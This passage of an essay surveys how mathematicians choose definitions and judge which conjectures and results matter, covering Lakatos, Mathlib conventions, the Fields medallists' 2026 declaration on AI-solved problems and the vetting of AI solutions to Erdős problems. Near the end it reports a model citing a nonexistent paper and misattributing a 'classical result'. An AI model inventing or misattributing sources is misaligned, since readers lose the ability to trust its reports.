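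One can also dispute the count. The urchin gives −6 if its faces are 12 interlocking five-pointed stars, but 2 if the same shape is seen as 60 triangles with 90 edges and 32 corners. Louis Poinsot used the first count in 1809 to show that the formula fails for some star-shaped solids, yet in 1858 he maintained that it holds for all of them. The picture frame's total also depends on the definition of a face. If the front and the back each count as a single ring-shaped face, with no edges at the mitred corners, the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

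Lakatos favoured *lemma-incorporation*, which uses the failed proof. As the philosopher Gregory Currie describes it, the mathematician finds the premise that the counterexample violates, states it explicitly if it was hidden, and makes it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame violates the assumption that the surface stretches flat once a face is removed. Adding that assumption as a condition excludes the frame but keeps the L-shaped block, which a restriction to convex solids would have excluded. The new condition comes from the proof, so there is a reason for it beyond excluding the frame.

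Mathematicians have often doubted that this pattern extends beyond polyhedra, where anyone can picture the counterexamples. To answer them, the editors of the book version of *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos 1976) added a case from his doctoral thesis. Cauchy had argued that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. Between 0 and 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it jumps to 1. Examining the proof led mathematicians to the concept of uniform convergence, now taught in every analysis course, which requires the functions to approach their limit at all points together. With that condition, the theorem is true. Two cases are too few to establish a general law, and Paolo Mancosu, in his preface to the book, expects scholars to go on disagreeing about how typical they are.

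*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) discusses Yehuda Rav's stronger claim that new concepts in mathematics are inseparable from the search for proofs. The later history of Euler's formula suggests that counterexamples can matter as much. Topologists moved from asking which solids give 2 to asking what the total measures, and the solids that monster-barrers wanted to exclude revealed the answer. For a surface in one piece with g tunnels through it, the total is 2 − 2g, provided that no face has a hole. The frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces that give 2 each, so its total is 4.

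Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, thinks that there was no answer to whether the word "polyhedron" had included picture frames all along. Nothing mathematicians had said or done before Lhuilier settled the question, so they had to decide. Some narrowed the concept and others widened it, and in his view both proved fruitful.

### Precision, purpose and fruitfulness

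Precision is an obvious standard for definitions, because a definition fixes what a theorem is about and no proof can be more exact than the definitions it relies on. Manin's *Interrelations between Mathematics and Physics* accordingly treats rigorous definitions alongside rigorous proofs when it analyses how mathematics and physics diverged in the early twentieth century. But precision excludes few candidates. Both definitions of a prime are precise, and so is the one that makes Euler's formula true by stipulation. A proof assistant can therefore enforce precision completely and still leave open which definition to choose.

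Tanswell (2017) sees the choice as *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts, which philosophers also apply to ethical and social concepts. He follows Lakatos in treating mathematical concepts as open to improvement, and he borrows Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are using and the one they actually use in practice. He applies this distinction to the foundations of set theory, but it also fits the older cases. Cauchy thought he was proving a result about all polyhedra, but his argument worked only for surfaces that can be stretched flat. People who thought of primes as numbers without divisors were relying on the product property whenever they used unique factorization.

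Which definition is better depends on what it is for, and mathematicians have different purposes. Lakatos remarks that defining a polyhedron as a surface suits topologists, who care about polyhedra mainly as a tool for studying surfaces. The definition is less useful to a geometer interested in solids. Two and a half centuries of theorems about polyhedra have not produced one definition for everybody. Abrams and Elkind (2019), in *Word choice in mathematical practice*, describe a recent and explicit conflict of approach over the word.

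Tappenden offers a more specific standard, fruitfulness. A good definition leads to results with significant consequences, especially results that explain why something is true. His main example is the Legendre symbol, which at first looks like a notational trick. A number n is a square modulo p if some square number leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p. For example, square numbers leave remainders 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so 2 is a square modulo 7, but 3 and 5 are not. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not.

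The symbol is useful for stating quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about two different odd primes p and q. In words, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one of them is a square modulo the other. With the symbol, this becomes a single equation:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the theorem had eight cases. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce them to two.

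A sceptic can reply that the Legendre symbol only moves the cases into its definition. In the same way, one could "unify" the theory of milkshakes and the planet Saturn by defining a word for anything that is one or the other. Tappenden answers that mathematicians can investigate whether the symbol is artificial, and have done so. The symbol respects multiplication. For example, 3 and 5 both have the value −1 modulo 7, and their product, 15, leaves remainder 1 and has the value (−1) × (−1) = 1. This isn't obvious from the three-part definition. Much later, Emil Artin proved a far more general reciprocity law using a function now named after him, and the Legendre symbol is the simplest case of that function, although nobody designed it with that in mind.

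This standard works well for the other examples. It favours the product definition of a prime and explains why defining polyhedra by Euler's formula is useless. But it has two weaknesses. First, somebody must decide which consequences are significant, as Tappenden recognizes. He relies on explanation as a benchmark because philosophers have studied it more than the other considerations, and he does not claim it is the only one. Second, the evidence comes long after the definition. Artin's law came more than a century after Legendre's symbol, and a mathematician in 1800 could reasonably have dismissed the symbol as a convenience.

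Popularity can also distort the evidence for a definition, as the definition of "same size" illustrates. Euclid held that the part is smaller than the whole, which implies that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. But pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches every positive whole number with an even one, which suggests that there are equally many. No definition can respect both principles for infinite collections. Georg Cantor based the modern theory of infinite sets on the pairing principle. According to Shapiro, Mancosu has shown that a consistent theory can keep Euclid's principle instead, though it is less elegant and needs some rather arbitrary choices. Those drawbacks are a mathematical reason to prefer Cantor's definition. The number of theorems that use his definition is weaker evidence, because far more people have worked with it.

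### Choices that formalization forces

Readers of ordinary papers can reconcile small differences between definitions themselves, but whoever writes a formal library has to settle them. *Formalizing invisible mathematics* (Bauer, 2023) gives the example of a monoid, a collection with an operation such as multiplication that has a neutral element, as 1 is for multiplication. One paper may define a monoid as a collection with an operation for which a neutral element exists, while another may list the neutral element as part of the structure. Any mathematician would use results from one paper in the other, but a proof assistant needs an explicit translation.

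The difference can matter. For example, under ordinary multiplication, the map from the monoid {1} to the monoid {0, 1} that sends 1 to 0 respects multiplication, because 0 × 0 = 0, but it does not preserve the neutral element, which is 1 in both monoids. A reader of the paper that only asserts that a neutral element exists could take this map for a structure-preserving one. Mathlib makes the neutral element part of the structure and requires structure-preserving maps to preserve it.

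Mathlib's convention that dividing by zero gives 0 can cause misformalizations, but it also simplifies many statements. A function in Lean returns a value for every input of its type, so division of real numbers has to return something for 1/0. Mathlib's designers could have required a proof that the denominator is not 0 for every division, but that would have cluttered thousands of statements. The convention causes no contradiction, because the theorem that b × (a/b) = a still requires b to be nonzero. Other rules no longer need such a condition. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, since both sides are 0 when c is 0. The convention is convenient because it saves a great deal of work, but it is not fruitful, since nobody considers it a discovery about division.

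Mathlib's definition of a limit is more plausibly an improvement on the textbook one. A calculus course gives separate definitions for f(x) approaching a number in five cases: as x approaches a, approaches a from the left, approaches a from the right, goes to infinity, or goes to negative infinity. If the output can behave in the same five ways, there are 25 kinds of limit, and the rule for the limit of g(f(x)) has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cases. On paper an author proves one case and leaves the rest to the reader, but a library would need proofs of all 125.

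Mathlib replaces the 25 definitions with one, based on *filters*, which Henri Cartan introduced in 1937. A filter is a collection of sets that describes a way of approaching something. The filter for "x grows without bound" consists of all sets that contain every sufficiently large number, and the one for "x approaches a" consists of all sets that contain some interval around a. A function f tends to the filter G along the filter F if, for every set in G, the inputs that f sends into that set form a set in F.

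The combination rule now has a short proof. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. For any set in H, the inputs that g sends into it form a set in G, and the inputs that f sends into that set form a set in F. This covers all 125 cases. Most calculus teachers avoid filters because they are abstract, but in a formal library they remove enough repetition to justify the abstraction. The same two definitions can therefore rank differently for a student and for Mathlib.

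Formalization can also lead to new concepts. If we start with the whole numbers and allow division by 2 and then by 3, we get the fractions whose denominators are products of 2s and 3s. Allowing division by 6 at once gives the same fractions, and mathematicians treat the two results as the same. In a proof assistant they are different objects, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other. Mathlib deals with this by defining such systems through their properties, so that any construction with those properties qualifies. Vladimir Voevodsky went further and proposed an axiom, univalence, that makes precise the habit of identifying equivalent objects. It became the basis of a new foundation for mathematics. Bauer expects more discoveries from small details that mathematicians have long ignored.

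Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect on a smaller scale in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They write that part of the joy of formalizing by hand is finding ways to make concepts more elegant, more efficient and better suited to their purpose. They also report that a company, Math, Inc., used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The team already working on the 8-dimensional case tried to clean up the code, but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with much help from AI. The theorem had never been in serious doubt, so a formal proof that others could not build on added little.

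### A theorem whose definitions were the hard part

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a case in which good definitions made a theorem easy to prove. The example comes from Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. Bessis sensed that a certain kind of theorem should exist, but existing concepts gave him no easy way to state it. The hard part, he writes, was finding a framework in which it was easy to express. Once he had the definitions, the exact statement (Theorem 0.5 of his preprint) was straightforward, and so was the proof, which takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory.

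The short proof relies on a lot of preliminary work. Bessis had to replace the axioms behind a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general ones and check that the old arguments still worked. He compares this to a giant find-and-replace, and he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of detail that a kernel would have required. The definitions turned most of this work into routine adaptation. Michael Spivak, in a textbook that Tappenden quotes, describes a more polished example, Stokes' theorem, which is a central result of calculus in several dimensions. He says the theorem is trivial because its terms have been properly defined, but that it still has significant consequences.

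Bessis's account is his own recollection, but later mathematics supports his view of the definitions. Other authors have cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book on Garside theory adopted its language and supplied many of the missing preliminaries. Bessis used one of the definitions, Definition 9.3, as the key ingredient in a proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2015.

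Bessis thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he proved the K(π,1) conjecture, but he owes his reputation to that proof and never submitted the preprint to a journal. Lipton wrote in *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* that he could not imagine a leading computer science conference accepting a paper that contained only a new definition.

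## How do mathematicians decide which conjectures matter?

Lean can verify that 48,211 + 7,093 = 55,304, along with endless similar sums, so truth alone does not make a statement worth proving. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, notes that every true theorem has the same logical value, True, and concludes that a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it. Others would say that people discover that value, but Lean does not supply it in either case.

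Mathematicians have to judge whether a conjecture matters before anyone has proved it, often when deciding whether to spend years on it. In *Mathematical Problems*, the lecture behind his list of 23 open problems, Hilbert (1900) said that judging a problem's value in advance is difficult and often impossible, because the value depends on what mathematics eventually gains from the problem. Some researchers have tried to compute how interesting a statement is, but mathematicians mostly rely on reasons they can debate.

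### Where a problem might lead

Hilbert thought a good problem should be clear and easy to grasp, and hard enough to tempt people without being hopeless. He also thought it should lead towards undiscovered truths. The sum above is clear but too easy to tempt anyone. The Collatz conjecture meets the tests of clarity and difficulty, so whether it deserves years of work depends on where it might lead, which is much harder to judge.

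Mathematicians can judge a conjecture partly by its consequences, which they sometimes work out before anyone has proved it. They have done this with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to x with a formula called the logarithmic integral. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 1 trillion, that limits the error to about 1.1 million in a total of about 37.6 billion primes. Many other theorems also assume the hypothesis, and a proof of it would establish all their conclusions.

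Other conjectures matter because they link fields that seemed unrelated. André Weil proposed such a link between counting and shape. For example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions (x, y) modulo 7, where only remainders after division by 7 matter, or 12 with the "point at infinity" that geometers add to such curves. If x and y are complex numbers instead, the solutions form a surface shaped like a doughnut, with one hole. Weil proved in the 1940s that if the surface has g holes, the number of solutions modulo a prime p differs from p + 1 by at most 2g√p, apart from a few exceptional primes. For this equation modulo 7, that allows from 3 to 13 solutions, including the point at infinity.

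In 1949 André Weil conjectured that the shape formed by the complex solutions of polynomial equations constrains the number of solutions over finite fields, whatever the dimension of that shape. Nobody had the tools to prove it, so Alexander Grothendieck and others rebuilt much of algebraic geometry to create them. Pierre Deligne published the last part of the proof in 1974.

Robert Langlands proposed a much wider network of links in 1967, now called the Langlands program. Artin's reciprocity law, which contains the Legendre symbol as its simplest case, is one of its starting points. We can see another link in the program with the same curve. Multiply out this endless product:

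q(1 − q⁶)⁴(1 − q¹²)⁴(1 − q¹⁸)⁴… = q − 4q⁷ + 2q¹³ + …

Modulo 7, p + 1 minus the number of solutions is 8 − 12 = −4, which is the coefficient of q⁷. Modulo 13 the curve again has 12 solutions, and 14 − 12 = 2 is the coefficient of q¹³. The match continues for every larger prime, although the product has no visible connection with the curve.

In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed problems that hinted at a link between elliptic curves and modular forms that is now central to number theory. They grew into the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that this conjecture would imply Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that had looked isolated for three centuries. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's theorem by that route in 1995.

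The Langlands program also shows that the number of solved problems can be a poor measure of a field. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) writes that OpenAI's 722 papers made barely any progress on the program's general problems. He adds that even solving all of those problems would not have "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

### Problems valued for their methods

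A problem can also be worth solving for the method a solution would need, even if nobody needs the answer. Gowers gives an example from combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (around 2000). Among any six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Five people are not enough. R(k) is the smallest number of people that guarantees such a group of k, so R(3) is 6.

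Simple arguments show that R(k) lies between 2^(k/2) and 4^k. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number, though he knew that many mathematicians would see this as a puzzle rather than serious mathematics. He defended the problem by examining why the known proof stopped at 4. That proof concentrates on the acquaintances of a few people and ignores the rest of the network. A better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole network, and graph theory had no model for such an argument. Gowers concluded that a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique.

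In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe proved a bound with a number slightly below 4. They used a new technique, the book algorithm, which a larger group later extended to networks with more than two kinds of relationship. More than twenty years earlier, Gowers had correctly judged what a solution would bring.

Supporting evidence plays a different role. It helps mathematicians judge whether a conjecture is true, and so whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Calculation is the most obvious kind of evidence, but it can mislead. The Mertens conjecture concerns whole numbers that are products of distinct primes. Some have an even number of prime factors (including 1, which has none), and the rest have an odd number. The conjecture was that, for every n greater than 1, the counts of the two kinds up to n differ by less than √n. This held for every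 n tested, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it fails for some n, without finding one. A proof in a related setting can be more persuasive than many checked cases. Deligne's theorem includes a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations modulo p, and many mathematicians took it as a reason to believe the original.

### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

How much weight a mathematician gives to each of these reasons depends partly on temperament. Gowers suggests a test with two statements:

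- The point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better.
- The point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems.

In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who seek understanding to become better at solving problems. He writes that most mathematicians see truth in both views, but many agree more strongly with one. Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said in 1984 that he had practically never started out with a goal other than understanding. Erdős was a problem-solver, though his problems often led the people who worked on them somewhere unexpected. In a blog post about the essay, also titled *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the philosopher Corfield (2007) describes the contrast as a difference in aesthetic.

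Which conjectures matter also depends on the field. In algebraic number theory, progress often comes from combining many existing results, so a conjecture matters more if it fits into a large structure. Someone who spends years working alone on a less famous problem may find that nobody considers it significant by the time they solve it. In graph theory, the basic objects are easy to grasp, and the interesting problems are open because the standard techniques do not easily apply.

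Gowers argues that combinatorics is organized by general principles, which people rarely state as theorems. He is replying to theory-builders, who have sometimes dismissed the field as a collection of unconnected puzzles. His main example is Erdős's proof that R(k), the smallest number of people that guarantees k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers, is at least 2^(k/2). Suppose we toss a coin for each pair among 32 people to decide whether they know each other. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs, so the chance that all 45 come out the same is 2/2⁴⁵. There are about 64.5 million groups of 10, so the expected number whose pairs all come out the same is about 0.000004. Because this average is below 1, at least one outcome has no such group, so R(10) is greater than 32.

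Erdős's proof of a lower bound for Ramsey numbers is easy, and it did not settle a long-standing question. According to Gowers, it is famous because it taught mathematicians to show that an object with a desired property exists by choosing one at random. Later proofs depend on that principle even when they do not use the theorem. A theory-builder may call a result deep because it rests on a long chain of theorems, but overlook the depth of a result that rests on an equally long chain of principles.

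Gowers lists seven ways one field can help another. The most direct is a theorem with an immediate use elsewhere, and the least direct are shared habits of thought and talent. Anyone who counts only the direct kind will undervalue fields like his. Theory-builders can point out that abstraction has helped solve problems. According to *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), today's conceptual style gained ground in the early twentieth century largely because it offered powerful ways to solve classical problems.

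### Surprising successes and abandoned problems

Hilbert's favourite example of a problem with unexpected benefits was Fermat's Last Theorem, which he called very special and apparently unimportant. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers", which Dedekind later developed into his ideals. By 1900 this theory was central to number theory, and Hilbert credited Fermat's problem with inspiring it.

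The historian Harold Edwards later argued that Kummer cared more about generalizing quadratic reciprocity than about Fermat's problem. This weakens Hilbert's example, but Kummer did apply his theory to Fermat's problem, at first settling it for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Hilbert's simpler example is Johann Bernoulli's challenge to find the curve down which an object slides fastest between two points. The calculus of variations, which finds the best curve or surface for a given purpose, grew out of that problem and others like it.

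Hilbert also remarked that each age solves the problems of the previous one or casts them aside as profitless. He helped bring about a well-known case himself, in the study of invariants. If we replace x by x + 1 in ax² + bx + c, the coefficients change but b² − 4ac stays the same. Algebraists call such a quantity an invariant, and in the nineteenth century they worked hard to list the basic invariants of more complicated expressions. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that a finite list always exists for expressions in two variables. The main open question in the field became whether this was true for any number of variables.

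Hilbert proved around 1890 that all the invariants of any algebraic form can be generated from a finite list, but his general argument did not produce the lists. Many were still missing, but mathematicians lost interest in computing them because the larger question no longer gave the work a purpose. Interest revived in the twentieth century, when geometers and people working on computer algebra found new uses for invariants. A problem can therefore lose its importance without being solved, and regain it later.

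### The Fields medallists' argument

For most of this history, mathematicians could judge a problem's importance partly by what happened when someone solved it, but AI has disrupted that habit. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes ten major problems that OpenAI announced it had solved in August. For one of them, its AI constructed the first non-sofic group. Gowers understood the question of whether such a group exists to be one of the most important open problems in group theory. On 8 September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Three days later Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

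The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The primary goal of research mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Famous problems served as landmarks for measuring it, because solving one was "a certain sign" of new insights and methods.
3. Other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught those insights, ideally until they reached textbooks.
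4. Solving problems was therefore a tool for gaining understanding and a proxy for it.
5. AI systems can now produce the solution directly, often with no proper account of the ideas, so the proxy no longer tracks the goal.
6. Mass production of solutions could therefore harm mathematics, by destroying the "fertile ground" in which new ideas grow.

Tao had already explained in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), why a proxy like this might fail. Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, building theories and training students. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so they could pursue one or two and leave the rest unstated. Tao expects this to break down under Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

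Tao applies the law to the stages a solution goes through to become part of mathematics. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept it and absorb it into the standard theory. AI greatly speeds up finding and verifying proofs, but accepting and absorbing them depends on slow human work. Tao therefore expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can digest them.

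### Does the argument hold?

The second step is too strong as it stands. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted him with a computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check the equation, but it does not explain why these numbers work. Someone could therefore settle a famous problem without much insight long before modern AI.

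The sign was still fairly reliable for problems that no known method could solve, because a person who solved one had usually found a new idea and could explain it to others, as the Ramsey problem illustrates. This inference can fail for an AI solution, because the proof may contain no new idea, or one that no person has yet extracted.

An example from elliptic curves seems to fit the first possibility. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard reports that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze compared the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 with the earlier record, a curve of rank 29 found by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. The rank 29 curve came with a geometric explanation. The newer ones came only with equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't learn anything really".

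But other AI results do contain new ideas. Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the OpenAI papers, although he called the writing atrocious. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas and do much more than quickly carry out arguments that a strong researcher would know. The medallists' argument does not require AI solutions to lack insight, since they speak of "AI-conceived ideas" that will never come fully alive unless mathematicians develop them. The first five steps therefore support only the conclusion that an AI solution does not show that people understand more than they did before.

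How much this matters depends on why people wanted the solution. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes a theorem, even if nobody had explained the proof to human readers. But if the first improvement on 4^k had been a Lean file nobody could follow, combinatorialists would have learned that a smaller number was possible, but not the technique that Gowers thought made the problem valuable. The proxy argument is therefore much more convincing for problems valued for their methods than for those valued for their consequences. Many famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, are valued for both.

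The sixth step needs further support. If solutions no longer indicate understanding, mathematicians should stop using them to measure it, but this does not mean the solutions do harm. The medallists are also concerned because spending years on problems teaches people to understand mathematics and ask new questions.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, supports them on this point with a story. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He did not prove the theorem, but he found the general pattern for nth powers, and understood the topic much better when he later met it in class.

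The story can also count against the claim of harm, because Gowers learned from a problem, the case of cubes, that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. Gowers did not know it was solved, however, and a professional can rarely build a career on known results. Any harm therefore depends partly on what universities and journals reward. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress nevertheless stalls. He blames the design of institutions and believes that mathematicians can avoid this outcome. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he argues that human understanding can deepen even as it becomes less necessary for producing interesting mathematics. András Juhász concludes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics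 but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

### Replies to the declaration

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he disputes that all mathematicians value solutions only as a proxy for understanding. Some mainly want to understand, and solve problems to that end, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps them do so. He worries that this second group could take the declaration to mean that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, a solution can be a goal in itself, though problem-solvers may not welcome every AI solution because they may want to find it themselves.

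In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he doubts that AI threatens it. He points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, so verified AI proofs give them more to build on.

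This answer is good when the theorem itself is useful, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but less convincing when the goal was to find a new method. Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now a routine task for GPS, and notes that nobody mourns the change. But sailors wanted to know their position, and GPS gives them that. Gowers wanted a new way to reason about networks, so a proof that didn't provide one would not give him what he wanted.

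M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears beside Nguyen's, also agrees that mathematics is about understanding. He asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but not at explaining them. If it learns to do both, the gap in the fifth step may be temporary. He also thinks the medallists should have criticized their own institutions, which have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) notes that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each solution, which made the measure a target long before AI companies adopted it.

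Solving a famous problem brought influence as well as money. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, says that the mathematicians who completed the last step of a major problem have been the ones who get to judge the importance of everything else. A workshop report, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), similarly describes a continuing tension between the values mathematicians profess and what they do.

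This history helps to explain why some people on social media accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Buzzard thinks the cynicism is unjustified, because experts have known for decades that prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a theorem. He does imagine, though, that a few years ago many of his colleagues would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to those who prove the hardest theorems. Now that AI proves hard theorems, they say the prizes are really for understanding.

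Older writings support him. In 1994 the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they have no quota of theorems to meet. Hilbert in 1900 and Gowers a century later valued problems for more than their answers. The charge applies more fairly to the reward system, which relied on solutions because they were easier to recognize.

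Braverman sees no need to apologize for changing the standards for judging results, since he considers it part of a mathematician's job. If someone discovered at noon how to make gold cheaply, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price by dinner. The comparison justifies giving less credit for a proof that has become easy to produce, but it doesn't determine what should receive the credit instead.

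In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) accepts that proofs were a proxy for understanding and suggests that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. This would reward work at the stage where Tao expects proofs to pile up. But Tao warns that people can over-optimize exposition too, because a highly polished AI text can make difficult steps look as easy as routine ones, so readers no longer know where to slow down.

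## How is a result judged to be new and significant?

Before anyone can give credit for a finished result, someone has to judge whether it is new and how much it matters. A correct proof can fail on the first count, as happened with number 397 in an online database of Erdős's problems. The problem concerns the numbers B(n) that count the ways to choose n things out of 2n, so B(1) is 2, B(2) is 6 and B(3) is 20. In 1980 Erdős asked whether a product of some of these numbers equals a product of different ones in only finitely many cases. The answer is no. One case is

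B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50)

and a simple formula gives infinitely many more.

In December 2025 Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, found a counterexample of this kind. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one independently. The database still listed the problem as open, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it had already appeared on a 2012 exam for high-school students. It was Problem 3 on the first day of the test China used to choose its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

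### How a new proof can turn out to be old

An earlier solution may use different vocabulary. Erdős problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space it takes to guarantee at least n different distances between them. The five corners of a regular pentagon, for example, have only two, so five points in the plane do not guarantee three. Erdős wanted to know how the number of points grows with the dimension. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered this in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper about "s-distance subsets". *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. In another case, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

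A result can also follow immediately from known theorems even though nobody has written it down. Aletheia solved problem 652 by an immediate reduction to published results. Feng and colleagues counted the solution as new, which is fair if "new" means that no earlier solution has turned up, but a specialist might say that the literature already contained the answer.

A proof can be new even if the theorem is already known. For example, an AI solution to problem 281 differs from the solution already in the literature. Someone assessing novelty therefore has to compare both the statement and the method with earlier work.

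### What a search can rule out

Lean has a command, `exact?`, that searches the imported library for a theorem that directly proves a given statement. If it finds one, the result is known, but the result may still be old if the search fails, because only a tiny part of the research literature has been formalized in Lean. The search can also miss a theorem that the library contains in another form. Logical equivalence can't determine which theorems count as the same, since any two provable statements imply each other, so the judgment depends on whether an expert would find the step from one to the other obvious.

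AI literature search is more useful because it covers ordinary papers and can match ideas expressed in different terms. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 helped them locate published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database had not marked as solved. They also report finding noteworthy partial progress on ten others and correcting a misprint in the statement of one more.

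In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post. The searches were still valuable because they recovered ten results that most mathematicians had forgotten.

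A literature search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds an earlier solution. Suppose an AI system solves 100 problems listed as open, and 50 of the solutions have already been published. If a search finds 80 percent of the published solutions, it will identify 40 and leave 60 that look new, including 10 that are not. A second search would help only if it found some of the papers the first one missed.

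Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how later searches can lose that independence. Tao had helped start an effort to run AI search tools on open problems and post reports of the results, even when the tools found nothing. The tools then began to treat these reports as authoritative, which interfered with later attempts to find literature that the first search had missed. Klowden and Tao compare this to "citogenesis", the cartoonist Randall Munroe's word for circular citation.

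Someone also has to read the papers that a search returns. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) shows an answer that a model wrote without internet access, which relied on a paper that does not exist. Training the model to use search tools made invented references much rarer, but the model still attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it.

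### The record on Erdős's problems

The Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that the database listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia checked its own answers and returned 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians then sorted them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
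| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

These figures are from March 2026. In January the team had counted five new solutions and eight published ones, but someone then found an earlier solution to problem 935. The count of new solutions had at one stage been nine. Each correction came from the literature, not from an error in the mathematics, and the team calls its count an upper bound on novelty. The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether solutions were already in print and whether they answered the intended question.

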